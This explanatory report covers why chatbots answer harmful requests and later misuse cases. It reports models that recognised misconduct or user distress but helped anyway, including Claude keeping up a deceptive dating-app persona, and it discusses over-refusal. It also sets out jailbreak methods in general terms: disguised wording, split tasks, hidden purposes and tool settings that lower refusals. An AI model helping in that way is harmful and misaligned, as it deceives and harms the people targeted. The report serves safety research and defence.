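# Misuse of chatbots when models fail to recognise harmful requests: the concerns of 2023 and the evidence since

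## What worried researchers in 2023, and how chatbots refuse requests

A chatbot is a program that responds to questions and instructions typed in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Like its rivals, it runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text. Such a model can write a fraudulent email about as easily as a cover letter, so companies train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests and add filters and monitoring. In 2023, police, researchers and the companies themselves warned that these safeguards help only when the model or a filter recognises that a request is part of something harmful, and many such requests appear harmless.

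Europol, the European Union's police agency, described the police version of this worry in *ChatGPT* (2023), a short report published on 27 March. Its Innovation Lab had run workshops in which Europol specialists in operational analysis, serious and organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and information technology tested ChatGPT on criminal and investigative tasks. Europol picked ChatGPT because it was the most widely used chatbot of its kind. The agency restricted a longer version of the findings to law enforcement, and in May it sent the short report to delegations at the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet.

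### What Europol found

The experts considered fraud first. Crude phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, used to be easy to spot because of their bad spelling and grammar. With ChatGPT, someone with only basic English could write convincing messages in the name of a bank or a chief executive, adapt them to the victim and produce them in large numbers. The experts also considered impersonation of a particular person's writing style, fake social-media activity to promote a bogus investment, propaganda and disinformation, and background research for terrorists, such as how to finance themselves. On cybercrime, they found that ChatGPT could already produce basic malicious tools for people who couldn't program.

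The workshops used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4, in the same month as the report and presented it as less likely to give harmful answers. When Europol checked GPT-4, every criminal use that the experts had identified with GPT-3.5 still worked, and in some cases the harmful answers were more advanced.

The most important sentence in the report is about malicious code. ChatGPT's safeguards against it, Europol wrote, "only work if the model understands what it is doing", and a user who breaks the request into separate steps can easily get past them. A few pages earlier, Europol had written that ChatGPT doesn't fundamentally understand the meaning of human language, only its patterns and structure. Taken strictly, the two statements imply that the safeguards never work, but they often do. Here, "understands" need only mean that the model,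 or the filter beside it, treats the request as part of something harmful. A recognition failure occurs when a request is part of something harmful and neither the model nor the filter identifies it as such.

Europol also acknowledged that all the information ChatGPT provides is freely available on the internet, but argued that the chatbot makes it easier to use. People using a search engine have to find the pages, read them and put the pieces together, while a chatbot answers follow-up questions about the case in hand, so a person who knows nothing about some kind of crime gets started sooner. This is plausible, but Europol set the workshops up to observe how a model behaves when someone brings it a criminal task. They showed that specialists in a police agency could get these answers, but couldn't establish how much faster a real fraudster would work with them or how many fraudsters were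 trying.

Researchers outside the police were just as worried. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*, from the spring of 2023, described models that anyone could use for scams and phishing without programming skills, and a problem with no known fix. Much of the trouble came from jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. People shared them on internet forums, and OpenAI added the ones it saw to its training data, but new ones appeared. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called this a "whack-a-mole approach" to security. The article also warned about assistants that read web pages and follow instructions a stranger has planted there. The user is the victim in those attacks, whereas this report is about users who want the harmful help themselves.

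Europol expected some criminals to leave mainstream products and warned of "dark LLMs", chatbots without safeguards that someone might host on the dark web and sell as a business. Three years later, this had partly happened. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) described the dark web as an important hub for models that criminals had built or adapted to remove restrictions. It also reported, citing industry intelligence, that criminals frequently rely on jailbroken public models. The safeguards on ordinary chatbots therefore still hinder at least some criminals.

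### How a chatbot of 2023 learned to refuse

OpenAI described its safeguards in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks that it published with the model in March 2023. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages, and taught it to refuse harmful requests in the second.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up whatever helps with prediction, including law, chemistry, and how frauds and break-ins work, without being taught these subjects directly. OpenAI filtered the text beforehand, but the filter it describes targeted inappropriate erotic material.

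A model fresh from pretraining continues text and has no particular tendency to be helpful or to decline requests. The second stage adds both tendencies through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human trainers write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. The trainers then rank several answers to the same request from best to worst. OpenAI uses these rankings to build a separate reward model, which predicts how much the average trainer would like an answer. Finally, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

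A chatbot refuses when it declines to give the help a user requested, and safety training teaches it to decline or limit help with certain requests. OpenAI told its trainers to reward refusals for certain classes of request. Safety training is easy to overdo, and an early version of GPT-4 hedged too much and turned down innocuous requests. Declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

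To address this, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to grade the chatbot's answers. Following a written rubric, GPT-4 classified each answer as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, an answer with disallowed content, or a safe and helpful answer. OpenAI rewarded the chatbot for refusing requests that the company had marked as harmful and for answering those it had marked as safe. It also had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, so that the chatbot would learn to tell them apart.

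All of this depends on somebody first sorting the training requests into harmful and harmless. The sorting is based on the text of each request, so it can't identify a harmful request whose text shows no sign of harm.

Safety training also does not remove knowledge from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training with human feedback. According to the system card, the pretrained model's capabilities, including its potential to generate harmful content, remain latent. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but when it fails to refuse, it still has the knowledge to answer them.

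Chatbots also had safeguards outside the main model, including classifiers, which are separate models that label requests or answers as allowed or disallowed. The classifier Europol described in ChatGPT scored text for sexual content, hatred, violence and the promotion of self-harm, categories that don't cover a polite email from a made-up bank. OpenAI also used classifiers for other risks, along with human reviewers, to monitor traffic. It could warn, temporarily suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who repeatedly sent requests that broke the rules. Monitoring has an advantage over refusal because it can cover weeks of an account's activity.

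### OpenAI's tests

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before its release, which meant looking for failures by acting as attackers would. The group of more than 50 had expertise in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, healthcare and several other fields. They tested early versions with few safeguards as well as later ones, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the group was unrepresentative because its members were highly educated or had industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. These backgrounds probably influenced what they looked for. OpenAI used more than 100 external red teamers for a later model, according to its *GPT-4o System Card*.

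GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. Despite these improvements, Europol found that every criminal use still worked.

The 82% figure is compatible with Europol's findings. It measures the fall from GPT-3.5 in answers to disallowed requests, and some answers remained. It also covers only content that OpenAI had classed as disallowed, whereas much of what worried Europol, such as a plausible business email or a small piece of code, isn't disallowed on its face. Europol was also rechecking uses that its experts had already got to work on the older model. That is a much harder test than a broad set of requests, because a model can refuse far more often on average and still fail where someone has already found a way past its refusals.

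OpenAI acknowledged in the system card's opening summary that its safeguards were "limited" and, in some cases, "brittle". It wrote that training on attempted jailbreaks had made the model more robust but had not fully solved the problem.

OpenAI had also designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view. It had some evidence that they carried over to other languages but had not tested this thoroughly. On a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, translated into 26 languages, OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of the languages than any earlier model had in English. The company therefore knew that GPT-4 was capable in many languages but knew much less about whether it would refuse harmful requests in them. Disguised requests could be a problem even in English. According to a later revision of the system card, GPT-4 sometimes allowed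 an encoded request for an image when it had refused the identical request in plain words.

### Five ways a harmful request gets through

Between them, the police workshops and the company's tests turned up five rather different ways past the safeguards.

The user may disguise a harmful request by changing its wording, language or format, or by giving it a fictional setting. All the harmful content is still in the message, but the model or filter does not recognise it. Many jailbreaks work this way. The most ambitious are universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests to one system. Forum users had tried to build these for ChatGPT by early 2023. OpenAI quickly blocked the best-known one and more elaborate versions followed, but when Europol finished its report it knew of none that still worked.

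A user can also leave the purpose out. A fraudster who asks for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice is making the same request as many honest firms. This is a hidden purpose, a harmful use that cannot be seen in the messages sent to the model. Improving the model's understanding of those messages won't help, because the harm lies in what the user does with the text afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged a related difficulty with text that looks harmful. Its assessment of harmful content did not consider the context of use, although context plays a large part in whether content does harm. For example, a threat to kill somebody is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be acceptable in a story.

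Europol's own example was the split task, in which a user divides a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary. One step of a harmful computer program looks like a step of any other program. The harm arises only when the pieces are combined, which the user can do without the chatbot. A safeguard that judges one message at a time will therefore correctly judge each piece harmless and allow them all.

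Other requests are dual-use, meaning their answers can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI showed GPT-4 listing the security weaknesses in a piece of code. The code's owner needs that list to fix the weaknesses, but an intruder could use it to exploit them. A dual-use request can look alarming even when it comes from a professional doing her job, so a model that refuses everything alarming will mostly turn away people with legitimate reasons for asking.

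Finally, a model may comply with a plain request that its developer wanted it to refuse, because of how safety training generalises from its examples. This need not be a recognition failure, since a model can have every cue it needs and still comply. Casual users, who ask plainly or give up after a few tries, presumably succeed this way more often than any other, while a determined adversary has time to try all five ways.

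These kinds of requests call for different fixes. Better training and better classifiers could in principle catch all plain and disguised requests, because the evidence is in the message. To detect a harmful task split across many messages, someone has to look at them together. Judging a request with a hidden purpose or a dual use requires knowing who is asking and why, and no amount of training on text will provide that information.

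### Uplift, and the distance from an answer to a crime

When a chatbot answers a harmful request, the consequences depend on uplift, the usual term for how much more harm someone can do with a model than with the other means available. Europol's remark about freely available information was a point about uplift, though it didn't use the word. If a determined reader could have found the same information in an afternoon at a library, the chatbot has only saved them that afternoon.

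Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety testing has largely skipped this step. Red-team exercises, they complain, end as soon as harmful content appears, without finding out whether a user could act on it, and they rarely check what the same person would have managed with an ordinary web search. They propose experiments with three arms: people with conventional tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift is then a ratio,

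U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it).

If 10 out of 100 novices in a hypothetical study complete a task with a search engine, and 20 out of another 100 complete it with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is 2. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody can do the task without the model and somebody can with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that deserves the closest scrutiny.

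The ratio should be reported with the raw figures, because a rise from one success in a thousand to five gives the same ratio as a rise from ten in a hundred to fifty, though the threats are very different. Still, the basic comparison has become standard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also define an uplift study as a test of people with a model against a baseline such as the internet without it. Companies have written the idea into their safety policies, but not precisely enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one policy for setting its danger line at "material uplift" beyond public tools without defining how much is material.

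OpenAI had made a rough comparison of this kind in 2023. Its red team put a set of questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to both GPT-4 and traditional search engines. GPT-4 gave some uplift by shortening the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But OpenAI said that access to GPT-4 was not enough to make a weapon, because information is only one of the things needed. The others include materials and laboratory equipment that export controls and licences make hard to get. Many of the model's answers were also too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes.

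In fraud, a chatbot's output is closer to the harm itself, because the email is most of what the fraudster wanted from the chatbot and is ready to send. But fraud on a large scale also needs phone numbers, accounts and a way to collect the money, which other criminals sell separately. In October 2025 police in several countries arrested seven Latvians who, according to Europol, had supplied fraudsters and other criminals with phone numbers from at least 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards. Their customers had used the service to open more than 49 million online accounts.

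## Why a model answers a request it was trained to refuse

In *Jailbroken*, published in July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed two reasons why safety training fails to prevent jailbreaks. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Models are also trained to follow instructions, which can conflict with their training to refuse harmful requests.

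### The two causes

During pretraining, a model learns to work with text in many languages, formats and styles. Companies build safety training from a smaller and less varied set of examples. Wei and colleagues call the result "mismatched generalization": the model's ability to understand requests carries over to forms that safety training did not cover, but its tendency to refuse harmful ones does not. OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4's safeguards mostly in English, which left them open to this failure in other languages.

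They call the second cause "competing objectives". Training teaches a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to do what users ask and to avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but when a request sets them against each other, the model may favour one of the first two over safety. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, shows where the conflict comes from. In rough terms, its training algorithm maximised this quantity:

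score = reward from human preferences − penalty for drifting from the earlier model + credit for predicting ordinary text.

The last two terms help the model keep what it learned in pretraining. Only the first rewards refusals, and it also rewards helpful answers. So even while a company trains its model to refuse, other parts of the score can favour answering.

Both causes concern requests where the message itself reveals the harm, so neither is needed to explain why a model helps a user who hides a harmful purpose.

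### What the 2023 study measured

Wei and colleagues used the two causes to design jailbreaks. They tested these alongside popular ones from the internet, mainly on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

The researchers began with 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-team work, half from OpenAI and half adapted from Anthropic's. These were a hard test because the companies had used such examples to guide their safety training. The researchers also had GPT-4 generate a larger set and kept 317 requests that both models refused when asked plainly. They did not look at this set until they had collected their results, so they couldn't have tailored the jailbreaks to it.

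GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests when asked directly, and Claude answered none. The researchers then used jailbreaks to get both models to answer all 32. They succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated across the two sets.

The researchers counted a request as a success if any of the jailbreaks worked on it, and they tried 28 on the first set of requests. That is closer to what a determined adversary would do than to what a casual user would. But the most effective jailbreak worked on 94% of the 32 requests to GPT-4, so someone who already had it would seldom have needed a second attempt.

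The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted any that were on topic. They did not score accuracy or usefulness, though they said the answers often appeared informative and accurate. The percentages therefore measure how often refusal failed, not harm, because a vague or mistaken answer counts as much as a working one.

The evidence for the two causes is supportive but indirect, because neither company had released its model or training data for inspection. For some jailbreaks, the researchers removed or reversed the feature they thought made the jailbreak work, and GPT-4 then answered far fewer requests. Claude's results showed the limits of training against known jailbreaks. It resisted every role-play jailbreak in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, but it still answered every request when other kinds were used.

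### Recognising the harm and helping anyway

With either cause, the model might fail to recognise that a request is harmful, or it might recognise the harm and help anyway. Improving its understanding of requests would help with recognition failures but might do nothing when the model already recognises the harm.

Most safety tests count only refusals, so they can't show whether a model that answers a harmful request failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. They can also make a model look safer than it is, because they count refusals in which the model shows no sign of having understood why it should decline. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, scores recognition and refusal separately and identifies these "blind" refusals.

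Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) measured both things on the same requests in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*. They used 270 research scenarios from machine learning, biomedicine and the social sciences, involving issues such as fabricated data, plagiarism and privacy. Each scenario had five versions. Four asked for help with misconduct, from quite openly to very indirectly, and the fifth asked for legitimate help in the same situation. They put the resulting 1,350 requests to eight models from six companies.

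Researchers asked each model whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, then gave it the same request in a separate conversation. The models identified 92% of the misconduct requests as misconduct but refused only 58%. The gap was much wider for the least explicit requests, of which they identified 91% and refused 33%, than for the most explicit, of which they identified 98% and refused 85%.

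Models identified 91% of these least explicit requests as misconduct, but still helped with 66% of the ones they identified. This means that in about 60% of responses to these requests, a model helped with something it had elsewhere called misconduct. Of all the misconduct requests that each model identified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% and OpenAI's older GPT-4o helped with 72.5%.

These figures have two limitations. The models also called about one in four of the legitimate requests misconduct, so some of their apparent recognition may just be suspicion prompted by the question. And the researchers tested recognition and help in separate conversations, so they couldn't establish that a model noticed the problem while it was helping.

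Another experiment partly addresses the second doubt. Meguimtsop and Acuna told the models to state, before responding, whether the request would facilitate misconduct or a questionable research practice. Refusals of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 87%, and refusals of the least explicit ones rose from 33% to 76%. Reminding the models of ten principles of responsible research raised the overall rate to 86%. Refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 6% with the first instruction and to 4% with the second.

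For many of these requests, the models probably had the ability to recognise the misconduct but did not use it, since telling them to look for it should otherwise have had little effect. This was truer of some models than others. On the least explicit requests, the first instruction raised the refusal rate of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, from 8.5% to 86%, but raised that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick only from 5.6% to 31.1%.

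The same gap appears with more serious harms, though its size depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified a harm and gave guidance anyway at a rate of 4% for trafficking and 79% for surveillance. Safety training may have covered trafficking more thoroughly, or the models may have treated surveillance as a field with many lawful customers.

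Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can also help show whether a model failed to recognise a harmful request. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a scheme for labelling this reasoning, separates cases where a model writes that it should refuse but answers anyway from cases where it writes a justification for treating the request as acceptable. Only the second is a recognition failure, and a reader could not tell the two apart from the final answers alone.

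### Signals inside the model

With open-weight models, researchers can also look for recognition in the calculations themselves. At each point in a text, a model represents what it has processed so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers average the hidden states for a batch of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

harmfulness direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests.

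Researchers estimate how strongly the model represents a new request as harmful by measuring how far the request lies along this direction. They find a refusal direction in a similar way, by comparing requests the model refuses with requests it accepts. They can also push a hidden state along either direction, which is called steering, and observe what the model does.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal are different. They compared hidden states at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole input, just before the model begins to answer. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests at the first point, but resembled requests that the model accepts at the second. The model seemed to have detected that these requests were harmful and then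 moved towards answering them.

The steering experiment by Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changed the signals instead of just reading them. They added a question to harmless requests, asking the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though this can make a model refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore refuse a request that it still classifies as harmless. They also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place.

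Other jailbreaks do affect recognition of harm. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in five families of models and examined three types of jailbreak. One suppressed refusal, one suppressed recognition of harm, and one suppressed both. In each case, some harmfulness signal came back while the model was writing its answer, too late to stop it. This is one argument for judging the answer instead of the request in training.

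Producing a harmful answer seems to involve yet another part of the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to zero, choosing those that mattered for harmful answers but not much for ordinary tasks. Jailbreaks then produced far less harmful content, but the model could still identify harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. A little further training on harmful examples restored most of the model's ability to produce harmful answers, so the knowledge had mostly survived.

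Models that reason before answering can shift from refusing to complying at the last moment. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a small classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would refuse. In several poorly defended models, the predicted likelihood of refusal stayed high throughout the reasoning and fell sharply just before the answer. Better-defended models showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues infer from the high readings that the models had recognised the harm, but their classifier was trained on refusals, and Zhao and colleagues' results are a reason not to equate refusing with recognising harm.

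A recent example of mismatched generalisation comes from models that use tools, which are programs that let a model take actions such as changing a file or searching a database. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and in a setting where the models could use tools to act on the requests. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. The largest drop was in a small Llama 3.1 model, which refused 94% of the requests in chat and under 10% with tools.

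The researchers could still read harmfulness clearly from the models' hidden states in both settings, but with tools this signal had to be considerably stronger before a model refused. Just making the tools available lowered refusals in all eight models, even when they were told to reply in conversation. The models had evidently learned to refuse in chat without learning to refuse to the same degree when they could act.

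### When recognition does fail

Models do not always recognise that a request is harmful. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness and checked that all three versions of each request asked for the same thing. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the least explicit. Its internal harmfulness reading fell as the wording became less explicit, and was much lower for the requests it answered than for those it refused.

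Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original requests, because the model might have been right to answer the milder wording. For 297 of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, both graders found at least one harmful answer.

This fits the misconduct study better than it may seem to. Meguimtsop and Acuna's models identified the least explicit requests when asked to judge them, but a model carrying out a task may never make that judgement. When the researchers turned 32 instructions into questions about whether the action was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because calling the action unacceptable is one way to answer the question. Still, the rise is consistent with the idea that being instructed to do a task makes a model less likely to recognise what is wrong with it.

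There is also some doubt about what the internal readings measure. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on hidden states to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data, but their accuracy fell on unfamiliar datasets, by 99 percentage points in the worst case. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocuous and kept the grammar, asking about bread instead of a bomb, for example. The classifiers still labelled most of these requests malicious because they had learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

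Karne found something similar in a separate safety classifier. Steering it along a direction of bluntness, learned entirely from harmless text, made it flag requests it had previously let through. So a "harmfulness" reading may partly reflect how blunt the request is. Zhao and colleagues' steering results are harder to explain this way, because steering changed the model's stated judgement about harm and not just its refusal. There is fairly strong evidence that refusing is a separate step from judging harm, but it is much less clear how closely the internal signal follows actual harm.

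### Whether larger models fixed the problem

Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023 that making models larger would not, by itself, fix either cause. A larger model with the same conflicting objectives would still have the conflict, and because it could interpret more kinds of input, the gap left by safety training may grow. For example, GPT-4 could interpret and answer some disguised requests that the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo could not interpret. They concluded that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter could miss harmful requests that the model can interpret.

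Results from later models largely support this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a set of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a minimal correlation, with an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that competition, found that more reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more resistant and made a negligible difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

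Comparisons like AISI's mix models from companies that put very different amounts of work into safety, which could hide an effect of model size. The tool experiments allow a somewhat cleaner comparison, because Rodríguez and colleagues tested three families of models in two sizes each. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused when told to act through tools, with sizes in billions of parameters.

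| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 9.6% (8 billion) | 60.7% (70 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 53.7% (8 billion) | 29.5% (32 billion) |
| Gemma 4 | 78.0% (12 billion) | 67.3% (31 billion) |

The larger Llama model refused far more often than the smaller one, but in the other two families the larger model refused less. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger model does not always refuse more. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) cites earlier research that also found that larger models are not consistently more robust, and that attackers who use more computing power do predictably better.

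AISI describes a case that closely matches the 2023 prediction, in which a more capable model can be easier to attack if it and the attacker can communicate in a form that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but some systems took its experts far longer to break than others. It attributes the difference mainly to how much effort and money companies put into building, testing and deploying their safeguards.

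## Fraud and propaganda made from harmless-looking messages

An online romance scammer needs the same kind of affectionate, attentive messages that a sincere person would write. The deception lies in who sends them and why. Translation raises the same problem, since the words of a love letter or an investment offer don't show whether the sender is sincere. Similarly, a political post may express an ordinary opinion and mislead people only because one office publishes it under a hundred invented names.

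A fraudster's request for a polite invoice reminder may not reveal its purpose. If one in 10,000 people who ask a chatbot for a warm message to a new acquaintance is a fraudster, and all the requests are alike, a filter that checks only the text must either turn away 9,999 other people to stop the fraudster or let the fraudster have the message. A much more intelligent filter would have the same two options. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places requests such as translation in a "gray zone", where only the context separates innocent use from abuse.

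Europol forecast that chatbots would make phishing fluent and propaganda easy to produce, and it was right about the fluency. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) had described networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation. It was less clear how much fluency would affect the number of people deceived. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' own accounts of operations they have shut down.

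### The dating apps

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the year's largest such account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the covert copying of Claude's abilities into other companies' models. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. They are therefore poor evidence of how often people misuse chatbots, though good evidence of what people can do with them. The report also omits operations that Anthropic failed to notice, which presumably include some of the best hidden.

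In the fraud case, an app studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised them as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles that users saw were AI personas. The studio used Claude both to build the apps and to hold the conversations. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person. The users, who Anthropic says were in the United States, got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more, so the studio had a reason to keep them talking.

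The studio hired real people to make the apps seem authentic by doing what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users back on social media. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap, and the studio used another model for profile pictures. Each AI company could therefore see only part of the operation in its own traffic until Anthropic shared what it had found.

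According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion product, and Claude could not see the charges or the deception from within any exchange. Companion products are legal and popular, and their users know that they are talking to software, whereas the studio had told the dating apps' users otherwise in its advertising, which Claude never saw. The instructions did tell the personas never to admit that they were automated, which could suggest deception, but a maker of interactive fiction might give the same instruction to keep its characters in role.

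Claude kept up the persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning and continued anyway. These resemble the misconduct requests that Meguimtsop and Acuna's models identified and then helped with. Safety training might have changed Claude's answer in these cases, because the user's messages contained evidence of harm. It would have done little about the other exchanges, where the user was just chatting with an invented person.

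The figure of 25,000 people is more reliable than most estimates of a scam's reach, because Anthropic took it from traffic on its own systems rather than from the studio's claims. But it counts people who had conversations, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of them paid or how much they lost.

In 2025 Anthropic had already found someone running a service that wrote dating messages for other scammers. The studio went further by leaving most of the conversations to the model, and it operated at a much larger scale.

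### The scam operation in Cambodia

OpenAI's main fraud case of 2026 involved more human work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia, probably in or near the border town of Poipet. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which could see parts of the operation that OpenAI could not.

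The network ran several kinds of fraud at once. Some members posed as romantic partners and later brought up investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others invented gambling bonuses that victims had to pay to unlock, or impersonated police officers and demanded fines. The network used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages, and produce advertisements and social-media posts. The scammers themselves ran the accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram, chose which story to use on each victim, told victims where to send money and asked for screenshots as proof of payment.

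The scammers needed some requests that a filter could reasonably have stopped and others that it had no grounds to stop. A request to translate a compliment shows no sign of fraud. But the network also generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, along with a fake trading screen. Requests for these are suspicious in themselves, although a film production might make them too.

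Members of the network also used ChatGPT to draft staff announcements, translate discussions of visas and work permits, and keep records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any particular worker's circumstances, but it considered the material consistent with many public reports of criminal groups in Southeast Asia luring people with job offers and then forcing them to run scams.

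OpenAI inferred from the scammers' messages that the operation may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The scammers also mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify those losses and doesn't know the total. Scammers have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses, so the estimate of hundreds is weaker evidence than Anthropic's count for the dating apps.

A case from February 2026 falls between the two in its use of automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another network from Cambodia, which posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its members typed some requests to ChatGPT by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI called unusual.

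### Propaganda that somebody has to distribute

Anthropic's report also describes nine influence operations, which are covert efforts to sway public debate. Claude refused some of the operators' requests. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and Claude declined. It also resisted work on a dossier for an election platform aimed at Malaysia, which it identified as material for political defamation. In both cases the harm was evident from the text. The first operator then attributed the allegations to anonymous sources, and those behind the election platform negotiated milder wording.

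Most of the work gave Claude less reason to object. The operator in the Central African Republic supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points for a radio station, and most of the resulting copy looked like the work of a local journalist. In another case, people producing material for Russian state media used Claude much like a sub-editor. When Claude marked some claims as unverified, one of these people told it to remove the caveats. Editors routinely give writers that instruction, sometimes because they have checked the claims themselves, and Claude could not find out whether this person had.

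Anthropic and OpenAI rate the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One is for material that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The scale measures how far material spreads, so an operation can receive a high rating without changing anyone's mind.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT to write social-media posts and replies, make logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise what those channels were posting. They also told it to remove signs that the writer was Russian. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong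 author's name.

Typical posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the institute rejects the accusation, and that one researcher listed as an author did not know the institute was using her name.

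OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two further operations that got closer to real audiences: a Russian one in Latin America and an Iranian one that wrote for news sites around the world. Both addressed readers through a seemingly independent organisation or author.

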